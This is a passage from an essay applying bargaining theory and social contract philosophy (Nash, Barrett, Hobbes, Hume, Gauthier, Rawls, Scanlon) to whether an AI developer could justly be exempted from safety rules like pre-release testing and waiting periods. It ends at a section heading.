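Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out which deal two rational and equally skilled bargainers should expect. He assumed that they would not settle for a deal if another was better for both, and that they would gain equally if their positions were symmetrical. He also assumed that removing options they would not have chosen anyway would make no difference. Together with the standard way of measuring preferences, these assumptions leave only one possible deal, the one that maximises

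(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u is what a side gets from the deal and d is what it gets without one. This is the Nash bargaining solution.

If Halden and the government would each get 1 unit without a deal, they split the 10 units equally. Each gains 4, and the product of their gains is 16. A split of 6 and 4 would give a product of only 5 × 3 = 15. If Halden would instead get 5 units without a deal, the split with the largest product is 7 for Halden and 3 for the government, so each gains 2. Halden gets a larger share because it has less to lose by waiting, even though its help is worth no more than before.

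The timing of the talks can also affect each side's bargaining power. If the waiting period is already law, Halden cannot release its model until the government agrees to a waiver. If they negotiate before the law exists, Halden can sell its model throughout the talks while the public goes without protection. The SANDBOX Act's automatic waivers would similarly help applicants, since a company would have little reason to offer concessions to an agency too busy to refuse its request.

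*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) analyses a game in which two sides take turns making offers and a deal loses value with every delay. If offers follow each other quickly, the side that loses less from delay gets more. Suppose a month's delay reduces the deal's value by 2% for Halden and 1% for the government. Halden then gets a third of the 10 units and the government two thirds. Sensitivity to delay therefore weakens the position of a developer that fears losing its lead, and of a minister who wants an announcement before an election.

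Bargaining without money can also be wasteful, as one of Nash's examples shows. Bill and Jack can swap possessions but have no money. Under the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. But the ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, they would gain 14 and 4, a higher total but a lower product, 56. With money, Bill could keep the ball and pay Jack instead.

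A government might exempt a developer from a test because it has little else to offer, even if the test protects the public more than it burdens the developer. It would do better to offer a less harmful concession, such as more laboratory staff so that the test takes ten days instead of thirty.

### When a threat to leave changes the deal

An outside option is what a party gets if it leaves the negotiation for good. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, show that the right disagreement payoff, which may differ from the outside option, depends on why the parties want to agree. If they dislike delay, the disagreement payoff is what each party gets while they are still negotiating. If they fear that some outside event will end the talks, it is what each would get after that event.

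An outside option works differently from a disagreement payoff. Suppose Halden and the government would split the 10 units equally by default, and Halden threatens to take its project abroad. The table compares the outcome under the outside option principle with the Nash solution if Halden's payoff from going abroad were its disagreement payoff and the government's disagreement payoff were 1.

| What the project abroad is worth to Halden | Halden's share if this is an outside option | Halden's share if this is its disagreement payoff |
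|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 |

If staying is worth 5 to Halden, threatening to leave for 4 changes nothing, because the government knows Halden would lose by leaving. If leaving is worth 6, the government must offer 6 to keep Halden, but it has no reason to offer more.

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this principle against the conventional method of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. The principle predicted people's actual bargains fairly well, but it depends on the rules of the negotiation. In the usual model, a party that wants to leave must first listen to an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. If a party can make a final offer and leave as soon as the other side refuses, several outcomes are possible, and in some of them the other side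 believes the threat to leave.

A government that hears such a threat should therefore find out whether Halden could earn the money abroad while still negotiating. If so, a project worth 4 would raise Halden's share from 5 to 6.5. If Halden would have to stop negotiating first, the government can ignore the project.

A party can sometimes make a threat credible by limiting its own choices. Halden might sign a contract that required it to pay a large penalty if it accepted the government's test. The economist Thomas Schelling gave many examples of how hard it is to make such commitments, and a public ultimatum is usually much easier to abandon than a contract. Governments also struggle to make their threats credible. A threat to ban Halden's model is weak if hospitals already depend on it and the government would have to reverse the ban within a week.

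### Keeping a large developer in the agreement

A voluntary agreement must also satisfy a participation constraint, which means that a party will join only if it does at least as well inside the agreement as outside. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties, which no court can force a country to sign. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reaches a pessimistic conclusion about how much such treaties can achieve, and *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a simple example with five countries.

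Each country that cuts its pollution gives up 4 units, and each cut gives every one of the five countries 3 units, including those that do nothing. Barrett assumes every country keeps the promises it signs.

| Countries that sign | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

The five countries would do best as a group if all of them signed. But any one of them could then leave and get 12 instead of 11, because the other four would still find it worthwhile to continue. Countries have the same temptation to leave when four or three signatories remain. The departures stop at two, because if either of those countries left, the other would give up too and both would get nothing. Perfect compliance by signatories does not solve this problem, since a country can avoid the duty by never signing.

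Barrett finds that large treaties can hold when each member is indispensable. If each country's cut costs it 149 units and gives every country 1 unit, 150 countries can sustain a treaty, because if one left, the rest would gain nothing. But each member gains only 1 unit from the treaty. In this model, many countries can all take part only when the treaty achieves little.

An exemption is one way to satisfy a developer's participation constraint, the condition that joining an agreement must not leave it worse off. Suppose a developer called Halden accounts for 60% of AI use, and four smaller developers account for 10% each. A voluntary code requires an outside test and a thirty-day wait before release. Signing would earn Halden $50 million through greater customer trust, but the test would cost it $30 million and the wait $40 million, for a net loss of $20 million. If the code exempts Halden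 from the wait, Halden gains $20 million by signing, so it joins.

Suppose the test prevents 1 unit of harm to the public for each percentage point of use it covers, and the wait prevents another half unit for each point it covers.

| Arrangement | Units of harm prevented |
|---|---|
| All five accept both duties | 150 |
| Halden is exempt from the wait | 120 |
| All five are exempt from the wait | 100 |
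| Halden stays out, and the others accept both duties | 60 |

Exempting Halden from one duty is twice as good as losing it. But the smaller developers may then ask for the same exemption. Suppose signing brings each of them $10 million, the test costs $3 million, and the wait costs $2 million as long as Halden waits too. If Halden can release a month before them and take their customers, the wait might cost each of them $9 million. Each would then lose $2 million by staying in the code, so they would have to be exempted too or allowed to leave.

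Exempting every developer is still better than losing Halden, provided that Halden would really have left. If it was bluffing, the exemption brought no benefit and reduced the harm prevented from 150 units to 120, or to 100 if all five developers became exempt. On these numbers, the government should exempt Halden if it sees more than a one-in-three chance of losing it otherwise. If the government expects the exemption to spread to all five, that chance must be above 56%.

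Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, argues that countries will often do better with a treaty that is "broad but shallow" than with one that is "narrow but deep". In the example, that would mean dropping the wait for everyone. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that countries don't have to choose between the two if each can accept a different obligation, as they did in the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The trade-off arises when all members must accept the same standard. Suppose eleven countries differ in how strict a standard they want and must vote on a single one. The sixth strictest, in the middle, will get its way. If only the five strictest countries join, the third strictest will get its way, so the smaller group adopts a stricter standard.

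That is probably the best theoretical case for tailored exemptions. It applies less well to AI developers, because they compete for customers. The countries in Gilligan's model harm each other only by polluting, so a lenient target for one does not make a strict target more expensive for another.

A government can also make staying out less attractive. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members, and nearly every country has joined. The EU applies milder pressure by sending more requests for information to developers that have not signed its code of practice, but Meta still did not sign.

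Barrett warns against carelessly applying the theory to other settings, because it assumes that nobody can compel a party to join. That assumption holds for treaties, voluntary codes and joint pledges, but not for a statute, which a developer can escape only by staying below its thresholds or leaving the market. A legislature that exempts a developer only to secure its participation may be making an unnecessary concession.

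### What an escape clause should cost

An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking or leaving the agreement. Almost all trade agreements have one. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why governments that want open trade would still agree to one.

In their model, two countries promise each other low tariffs, but neither knows how hard its own industries will press for protection in future years. Each year, a government can keep its promise, use the escape clause and accept a penalty, or break the agreement, which ends cooperation for good.

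Suppose a government values future cooperation at 10 units and gains 2 from raising tariffs in a quiet year, 6 in a difficult one and 15 in a crisis. The penalty for raising tariffs determines whether the government does so.

| Penalty | Quiet year (gain of 2) | Difficult year (gain of 6) | Crisis (gain of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| 4 | Keeps its promise | Escapes | Escapes |
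| 8 | Keeps its promise | Keeps its promise | Escapes |
| 12 | Keeps its promise | Keeps its promise | Breaks the agreement |

With a penalty of 1, the promise means almost nothing. With a penalty of 12, the agreement works until the first crisis and then collapses, as it would without an escape clause. With a penalty of 8, the parties use the escape clause only during the crisis, and the agreement survives. Rosendorff and Milner add that such a clause makes an agreement easier to reach, because neither side has to accept terms that bind it in all circumstances.

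A government accepts the penalty voluntarily and in public because it wants the others to keep cooperating, so an international institution only has to confirm that it has done so, not collect the penalty. Under world trade rules, a country that uses the main escape clause must compensate the exporters it harms, for instance by lowering another barrier, or accept equivalent retaliation. A country can avoid that compensation by instead imposing anti-dumping duties on imports it considers unfairly cheap. As the model predicts, countries seem to prefer this option. The United States opened 92 cases under its escape clause between 1975 and 1990, but American companies filed 77 anti-dumping petitions between 1994 and 1999 alone.

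The competitor clauses in developers' safety frameworks are also escape clauses, but using them has much milder consequences for the developer. OpenAI's reputation would probably suffer the most, because the company would have to announce that it was lowering a safeguard. Anthropic would have more internal work. Google DeepMind, and Meta under its 2025 framework, might face no consequences, since outsiders might never learn that they had relied on a competitor's conduct. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would compensate anyone for the extra risk, and neither company's clause has an end date, though Anthropic would have to justify itself again in its next Risk Report if it still relied on the comparison with competitors. Anthropic's promise, in version 2.0 of its policy, to push for regulation came closer to a penalty.

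A clause modelled on the trade rules would require a developer that relaxed one safeguard to tighten another, so that the public was no worse off. It would expire after a few months, and an outside auditor would confirm that the developer had done what it promised. The penalty for using the clause would be hard to set, but it would have to exceed what the developer saves in an ordinary month, or the developer would use the clause all the time.

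Escape clauses suit trade because a government can lower a tariff again after a bad year. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, had no such clause. A temporary exit from AI safety rules makes sense for duties that a developer can resume without lasting damage, such as meeting a reporting deadline, but very little sense for a safeguard against publishing a dangerous model.

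### Binding pledges in an AI race

A government could also let developers choose whether to make safety commitments, and punish only those that break them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares this approach with sanctions on all risky development.

In Han and colleagues' model, two teams race to build a powerful AI system. A careful team pays for precautions and advances one step per round, while a careless team skips them and advances 1.5 steps. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the teams share if they finish together. A careless team may cause a disaster and lose everything it has won. Han and colleagues then calculate which strategies spread in a population of 100 teams that tend to copy those doing well.

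In their main example, the prize is worth 100 units per round to a careful winner and 150 to a careless one, which finishes sooner. Leaving out the much smaller earnings along the way, each team can expect the following:

| | 20% risk of disaster | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both careless | 60 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Careless against a careful rival | 120 | 60 | 15 |
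| Careful against a careless rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 60% risk, the teams would be better off if both were careful, but each does better by being careless, whatever the other does. Han and colleagues find this dilemma at risks between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, teams learn to be careful without any rule. Below it, they earn more if both are careless.

Blanket sanctions do harm when the risk is low. If punishment takes little effort and slows careless teams considerably, most teams become careful even at a 20% risk and earn 50 instead of 60. A regulator could avoid this by punishing carelessness only when the risk is in the middle range, but it would need to know the risk and the speed of development in advance, and it usually knows neither early in a technology's life.

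Before each race, a team can voluntarily pledge to be careful, and the pledge binds both teams if both accept it. If a team breaks its pledge, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A team that never pledged can be careless without punishment.

The most successful pledging teams are careful with other pledging teams and careless with everyone else, so the pledge works like a competitor clause. At a 60% risk, two such teams earn 50 each, while a team that refuses to pledge always earns 30, so other teams start to copy the pledge. At a 20% risk, teams that refuse earn 60 from each other, and refusal spreads instead. Pledges help most in the middle range of risk when punishing another team greatly reduces the punisher's own earnings, because sanctions alone then leave many teams careless.

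The result depends on punishing teams that break their pledges. When punishment is inefficient, some teams pledge and cheat. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 has this weakness because it is not legally enforceable. Trump called it only "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting without signing, so companies could evidently decline.

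The missing penalty could come from a new law or an existing one. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as saying that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might also apply to a signatory that falsely said it was following the accord.

The teams in the model follow fixed strategies, but people do not always behave that way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied a race in which players could change course every round. Players tended to copy their rival's last move, and a higher risk of losing everything had no statistically clear effect on their choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models in a race of this kind and found that they played more extreme strategies than people did. If developers react as the human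 players did, an exemption that lets one developer move faster could make its rivals less careful, even if they are not exempt.

The biggest problem with the model is that a disaster wipes out the careless team's winnings but harms nobody else. This is why a 20% risk of disaster can count as acceptable for the sake of innovation. The two careless teams gain 20 units between them by taking that risk, so if a disaster would do more than 100 units of harm to the public, society would be better off if they were careful. The argument against blanket sanctions is therefore much stronger for a product that might fail commercially than for one that might help someone start a pandemic.

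### Agreement without fairness

Bargaining theory explains what two parties will agree to, and a party can get more for reasons unrelated to what it deserves. In the first example, Halden's share rose from 5 to 7 because it was able to wait. Nash called his solution a "fair bargain", by which he meant one that two equally skilled bargainers could reasonably expect. Binmore and colleagues are more careful, and write that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be.

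The people who bear the risk may also be left out of the negotiations. Suppose Halden and the government can choose between two deals, and each would get 1 unit without a deal. The first deal gives them 5 units each and harms nobody. The second adds an exemption that gives them 6 units each but harms people elsewhere by 8 units. They will choose the second because the product of their gains over having no deal is larger (5 × 5 rather than 4 × 4), although the total for everyone, including the people harmed, is 4 units instead of 10.

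An elected government is supposed to represent the people at risk and often does, but many of them may live in other countries or be too young to vote. Governments also have interests of their own. In Rosendorff and Milner's model of trade agreements, a government cares about consumers because they vote and about companies' profits because companies give money and political support. When the companies' influence grows, the government uses the agreement's escape clause. This keeps the agreement in force, but consumers pay higher prices as a result of the industry's lobbying.

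Some philosophers, notably David Gauthier, have tried to derive fair terms from bargaining by restricting what each party may bring to the negotiation. Without such a restriction, a developer's willingness to walk away may explain why it received an exemption, but it gives the people exposed to the risk no reason to accept that exemption.

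## Whether those who stay bound could agree to an exemption

Philosophers in the social contract tradition judge a rule by asking whether everyone it affects would agree to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two branches. Contractarians, who follow Thomas Hobbes, think rules bind self-interested people because they would gain by agreeing to them. Contractualists, who follow Immanuel Kant, think a rule must be justifiable to each person it affects, however little bargaining power they have.

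These philosophers wrote about citizens, neighbours and states. The discussion below extends their arguments to Halden, Orrin and real AI developers.

### Why a powerful actor would keep a rule

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people without a government would live in a state of war and would agree to rules to escape it. He then considered an objection from a character he called the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make promises, but sees no reason to keep one when he would gain by breaking it, especially if the gain would make him powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

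Hobbes replied in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* that breaking a promise might turn out well by luck but would still be unreasonable. Nobody can stay safe alone, so everyone needs allies. Others will accept the Foole as an ally only if they fail to realize that he breaks his word when it suits him, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on their making that mistake.

This reply covers only promises that the other side has already kept or that a government can enforce. Hobbes thought a promise was void if neither side had any security that the other would keep it. He added that someone who kept every promise when nobody else did would only make himself a prey to others. A developer could quote that to defend a competitor clause.

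But Halden could not rely on Hobbes once its rivals had done their part. If Orrin has already waited thirty days because of a joint pledge, Halden owes it the same wait. Nor could Halden cite a bad reputation that Orrin already had when they made the pledge. Hobbes rejected the idea that people may break faith with heretics or habitual promise-breakers, because a fault serious enough to release them from an agreement should have stopped them from making it.

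Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal in power, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. In *Of Justice* (1751), Hume considered unequal power by imagining rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier stresses that such creatures could still resent their position. They would have no rights because they had no part in the conventions that create rights.

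On this view, a developer would have little reason to accept a safety rule if it were so far ahead that it gained nothing from its rivals' restraint, and so useful that no government dared to punish it. The awkward implication is that such a developer would not need an exemption, because it would never have owed anyone a duty to follow the rule.

One reply is that power is uncertain and usually temporary. Suppose Halden loses 2 units of benefit by waiting thirty days while it leads, but would gain 6 units from its rivals' restraint if it fell behind. Suppose also that the rivals will show restraint later only if Halden waits now. Halden can then expect to gain from waiting whenever it sees more than a one-in-three chance of losing its lead. That condition seems easy to meet, since Anthropic's chief executive has described his company's lead as a matter of months. People also tend to overrate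 their own superiority. Hume observed that Europeans' advantages over Native Americans had "tempted us to imagine ourselves" free of all restraints of justice towards them.

Another reply is that a reputation for restraint helps a developer, because it attracts customers, staff and lenient regulators. The evidence for this is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, was resigning from Anthropic because both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Losing researchers hurts a developer, but the harm from one resignation is small compared with the benefit of a month's lead.

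Both replies apply only to those who might one day matter to Halden. A farmer who will never buy a model, sue anyone or vote in Halden's country is in much the same position as Hume's creatures, and so are people not yet born. The farmer gets some indirect protection if the danger is that an AI system kills everyone, because Halden's owners would die too. But the owners might accept a risk that the farmer would not, since they would collect most of the profit if all went well.

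### Which starting advantages count

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to show that self-interested people would accept fairer terms than this. His theory combines a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation with a limit on the advantages people may bring to the negotiation.

He called the rule minimax relative concession. Each side first claims the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than at the start. Its relative concession is the share of its possible gain that it then gives up:

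(claim − what it gets) ÷ (claim − starting point)

The two sides should choose the split that makes the larger of their concessions as small as possible.

If Halden and a government have 10 units to divide, and Halden starts with 2 and the government with 0, Halden can claim up to 10 and the government up to 8. Each could therefore gain at most 8.

| Halden gets | Government gets | Halden concedes | Government concedes |
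|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| 6 | 4 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The middle row is chosen because in every other row someone concedes five eighths. The Nash solution also gives a split of 6 and 4 in this simple case, and Halden again gets more because it started with more.

Gauthier's limit on starting advantages, which he called the proviso, forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that Gauthier made an exception for those who would otherwise become worse off themselves. Gauthier also distinguished worsening a person's situation from failing to improve it, which the proviso allows.

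The split therefore depends on how Halden got its 2 units. It may keep them if it earned them with better engineering, and the split stays at 6 and 4. But if it earned them by selling an unguarded model that endangered the public while the talks dragged on, the proviso disallows them. Both sides then start from 0 and can each claim up to 10, so they divide the units 5 and 5, and Halden's exemption should shrink accordingly.

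It is less obvious why a powerful developer would accept the proviso. James Buchanan thought bargaining should start from whatever people would end up with if they did not cooperate at all, and John Harsanyi thought it should start from the threats they could make against each other. Gauthier rejected both views, objecting that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable because it depends on ideology, historical advantage or unequal technology. People who accepted bad terms because they were weak will want to renegotiate when they are stronger. But this argument gives Halden no reason to respect the proviso towards people it will never want to cooperate with, so Hume's creatures remain unprotected.

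### Whether imposing a risk makes people worse off

Gauthier's proviso helps the public only if imposing a catastrophic risk on them counts as worsening their situation. In the ordinary sense, it surely does. People whose neighbour stores explosives in the cellar are worse off even if nothing ever explodes, and they would pay to have the explosives moved.

Halden could answer that it does not profit from the danger. Unlike a robber, who gains because the victim loses, Halden would earn just as much if its model were perfectly safe. This argument works when the danger is an unavoidable side effect, but not when it comes from a missing safeguard, because Halden then saves money or time by leaving the public exposed. Exemptions from safety rules nearly always involve a missing safeguard.

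Or Halden could invoke Gauthier's exception and say that it would lose its position to Orrin if it waited. The exception might excuse something Halden does to Orrin in self-defence, but it is much harder to see why it should excuse shifting the burden to the farmer, who is a bystander.

The best answer is that the model makes people better off overall. If it cuts a person's yearly chance of dying from disease by 0.2 percentage points and adds 0.1 points of catastrophic risk, that person is better off. But the gains and the risk may fall on different people. The farmer faces the same catastrophic risk as everyone else but may never get the medicine. The proviso never obliges Halden to release a helpful model, because withholding one only fails to improve people's lives.

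Consent would settle the matter, and Hobbes thought that nobody wrongs a person by doing what that person has agreed to. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI developers to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. He notes that the driver at least asks the passengers, while the head of OpenAI has asked hardly any of the eight billion people who share the risk.

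Häggström does not think each of them should have a veto, because that would stop every large engineering project, but he also does not think anything less than a veto counts as informed consent. He proposes that a well-informed electorate should decide, in elections where AI risk is a central issue. That would give an exemption much better standing than a private agreement between Halden and a ministry, although voters in one country cannot consent for people in another.

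### Choosing rules without knowing who benefits

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls removed bargaining power by imagining an "original position" in which people choose the basic principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) summarises this as not knowing their social status, talents or any other personal characteristics. Without that knowledge, nobody can tailor a principle to their own advantage.

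Someone choosing an exemption rule behind the veil might turn out to be Halden's founder, an engineer at Orrin, a patient waiting for a drug or the farmer. Rawls thought that people in this position would choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is the least bad. He recommended such caution for decisions in which people cannot trust their estimates of the probabilities, the safe option already gives them enough, and the alternatives could end in something intolerable.

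Exemptions from catastrophic safety rules meet the first and last conditions fairly clearly. Häggström points out that nobody has reliable estimates of the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe. It is more doubtful that they meet the condition that the safe option be good enough. Most people's lives remain tolerable if a model is delayed by a month, but for a patient who would die during that month, the worst outcome is death with or without the exemption. Playing safe therefore counts strongly against exemptions that save a developer money, but it does not settle cases where the delay itself causes deaths.

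Chung and Schiff cite another objection to Rawls, that his idealised choosers may overlook entrenched inequalities. They add that most people lack the access and expertise to judge AI systems. In practice, the officials who decide what people behind the veil of ignorance would choose will rely heavily on information from the developers.

A different argument concerns Halden's rivals. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed that when people limit their freedom for a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Rawls later called this the duty of fair play. If Orrin and three others delay their releases, and customers trust AI more as a result, Halden also gains from that trust and would be free riding if it released early.

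Robert Nozick objected in 1974 with a story about a neighbourhood that starts a public address system to broadcast music, news and stories. Each resident is supposed to spend one day a year running it. A man who has enjoyed listening, but never agreed to join, does not seem to owe the others a day of his time. Nozick concluded that people cannot create a debt by handing out benefits that nobody requested.

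Defenders of fair play usually reply that the duty falls only on those who willingly accept a benefit from a fair scheme. On that view, if Halden signed the joint pledge and advertises the fact, it has accepted the benefit and owes its share. A company that openly refused to sign, as Meta did with the EU's code, has a good case that it owes the signatories nothing on this ground. It may still owe the public a duty of care for other reasons.

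Fair play explains why Orrin could resent Halden's exemption, but it gives the farmer little basis for a complaint. If Halden and Orrin both skipped the wait, they would treat each other fairly, but the farmer would be in more danger.

### Rejecting a risk before or after it falls

Under T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, the farmer has a direct say. As *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) explains, Scanlon considers an action permissible if people can justify it to others on principles that no one could reasonably reject. The test compares the strongest objection any one person has to a principle with the strongest objection any one person has to the alternatives. Scanlon does not let small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a grave harm to one.

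Ordinary people may sometimes reason in a similar way. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) argue in *When rules are over-ruled* that people judging whether somebody may break a rule sometimes imagine the bargain those involved would strike if they could discuss the matter.

Risk makes Scanlon's test difficult to apply, because nobody knows in advance who will be harmed. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, discusses a million children who will all die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand children would die.

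Frick defends the ex ante view, which assesses each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Every parent could reasonably prefer the second vaccine for their own child, so no one has a strong objection to it. The ex post view assesses how people actually fare. About a thousand children will almost certainly die if the second vaccine is used, and their objection to it is much stronger than any child's objection to a limp.

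The same dispute affects exemptions. If a shorter test brings a useful medical model to everyone sooner, the ex ante view favours the exemption even though the model's errors will kill some users, but only if each person expects to gain. The farmer who bears the risk without the benefit can reject the exemption on either view.

Catastrophes change the picture, because they strike everyone together. Compare two models, each of which gives every one of a million people a 0.1% chance of dying:

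| | Errors strike people independently | One failure kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that someone dies | Almost 100% | 0.1% |
| Average number of deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The ex ante view treats both models alike. An ex post contractualist who discounts objections by the chance that anyone will have them would be far stricter about the first model, where deaths are nearly certain, than about the second, which could kill everyone, and that seems the wrong way round. Neither view can easily explain why a 0.1% chance of killing a million people is worse than a 0.1% chance of killing one, since the strongest individual objection is the same in both cases. Contractualists can reply that Scanlon's test covers only what people owe to one another and that there are other reasons to prevent the end of humanity, but then the case against such an exemption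 rests partly on those other reasons.

Contractualists still disagree about which view is right. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has implications most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends the ex post view instead. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities should receive reasonable compensation. That objection damages the case for an exemption that is defended on the grounds that everybody expected to gain but includes a liability shield like the one in Illinois SB 3444. Many people accept the risks of useful technology partly because they expect compensation if things go wrong.

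*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, which discounts objections by the objective risk rather than by the risk given what people know. These two risks could differ greatly for AI. Once Halden has trained a model, the model either has a dangerous hidden flaw or does not. Halden may estimate the chance of a flaw at 1%, but much of that figure reflects its own ignorance. If the flaw is there, the objective risk to the public might be far higher, and the public's objection would then be stronger. On this view, Halden's ignorance does not weaken anyone's objection, so Halden has a good reason to look harder for flaws before it asks for an exemption.

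### A careful developer must stay at the frontier

Writers on AI have used these theories in several ways. *The Social Contract for AI* (Snyder Caron and Gupta, 2020) proposes that society's acceptance of AI depends partly on a "socially aware" level of risk. Chung and Schiff compare AI governance with the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick and find failings by all five standards, though many of their examples concern automated decisions by governments. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies the contractualist test to the goals of AI systems, which it says developers should be able to justify to each stakeholder. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, much as a trustee does, even if no harm results. These duties do not rest on agreement, and they would not cover the farmer,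 who is not a user.

None of these works sets out when one developer may be exempt from a rule that binds the others. Hobbes suggested two useful tests. People making peace should not reserve a right that they would not grant to everyone else, and nobody should judge their own case. He wrote that a judge who stands to profit from the verdict has taken "though an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe".

Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier has support in the mutual-advantage tradition. Hume wrote that a virtuous man who falls among ruffians, far from any law, may arm himself with whatever sword he can seize, because his own regard for justice no longer protects anybody. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, makes a more measured case in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks the company is good for the world on balance, because its ability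 to do safety research, set an example and support regulation outweighs its contribution to the race. He is less sure of this than he would like to be.

But every rival can say the same, and several have. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity, that OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI then grew out of distrust of OpenAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If four companies each claim to be the most careful, at least three are wrong, so someone who knows only that a company has made the claim should give it at most a one-in-four chance of being true.

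That does not prove that the most careful company should stop. A principle that required careful developers to withdraw while reckless ones carried on could also be reasonably rejected, since it would leave the farmer in more danger. But the argument supports staying at the frontier, not a general exemption from safeguards. Halden could claim relief only from duties that would force it out of the frontier, and only where its presence there makes the public safer than its compliance would. Someone other than Halden would have to judge whether both conditions are met.

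### An emergency suspends the rule

Hume thought that extreme necessity suspends the ordinary rules of justice. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will keep them afloat without asking who owns it, and nobody expects people in a starving city to respect property. He argued that rules of justice bind because they are useful, so they stop binding when following them would no longer do any good.

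That explanation limits emergency exemptions from safety rules. A rule about lifeboats is still useful in a shipwreck, though property rights may not be. Similarly, a rule against releasing dangerous models is most useful when a catastrophe is close, so an emergency can justify suspending it only where keeping it would defeat its purpose. For example, if attackers were shutting down hospitals through a software flaw that only Halden's new model could repair, a thirty-day wait would cause deaths that the rule is meant to prevent.

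John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), allowed rulers to act without the law, and sometimes against it, for the public good, a power he called prerogative. His example was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Locke gave this power to the executive because legislatures are slow and cannot foresee everything, and he thought the people could restrict it if rulers abused it. The public has placed no such trust in a private company. The closest equivalent for Halden would be an official with the power to grant it a waiver overnight. Hume likewise assumed that, in less urgent shortages, the authorities would be the ones to open private granaries without the owners' consent.

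In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer set a stricter standard for what he called a supreme emergency. The danger must be imminent and of an exceptionally terrible kind, and there must be no other way to avert it. He thought Britain might have met this standard when it began bombing German cities and a Nazi victory seemed close. But Britain did most of the bombing later in the war, when it had other ways to fight. An emergency exemption therefore needs an end date, because its holders may not notice or admit that the emergency is over.

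Whether every rival could make the same claim depends on the emergency. If hospitals are under attack, both Orrin and Halden may help, and nothing goes wrong if both use the exemption. If the alleged emergency is that a rival is about to build a dangerous system, each developer can cite the other, and both could suspend their safeguards for as long as the race lasted. Anthropic's 2023 clause came closer to Walzer's standard than its later exceptions did, because it applied only if a reckless actor was likely to cause a global catastrophe, but Anthropic would still have decided for itself whether such an actor existed.

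### The most competent developer needs less supervision

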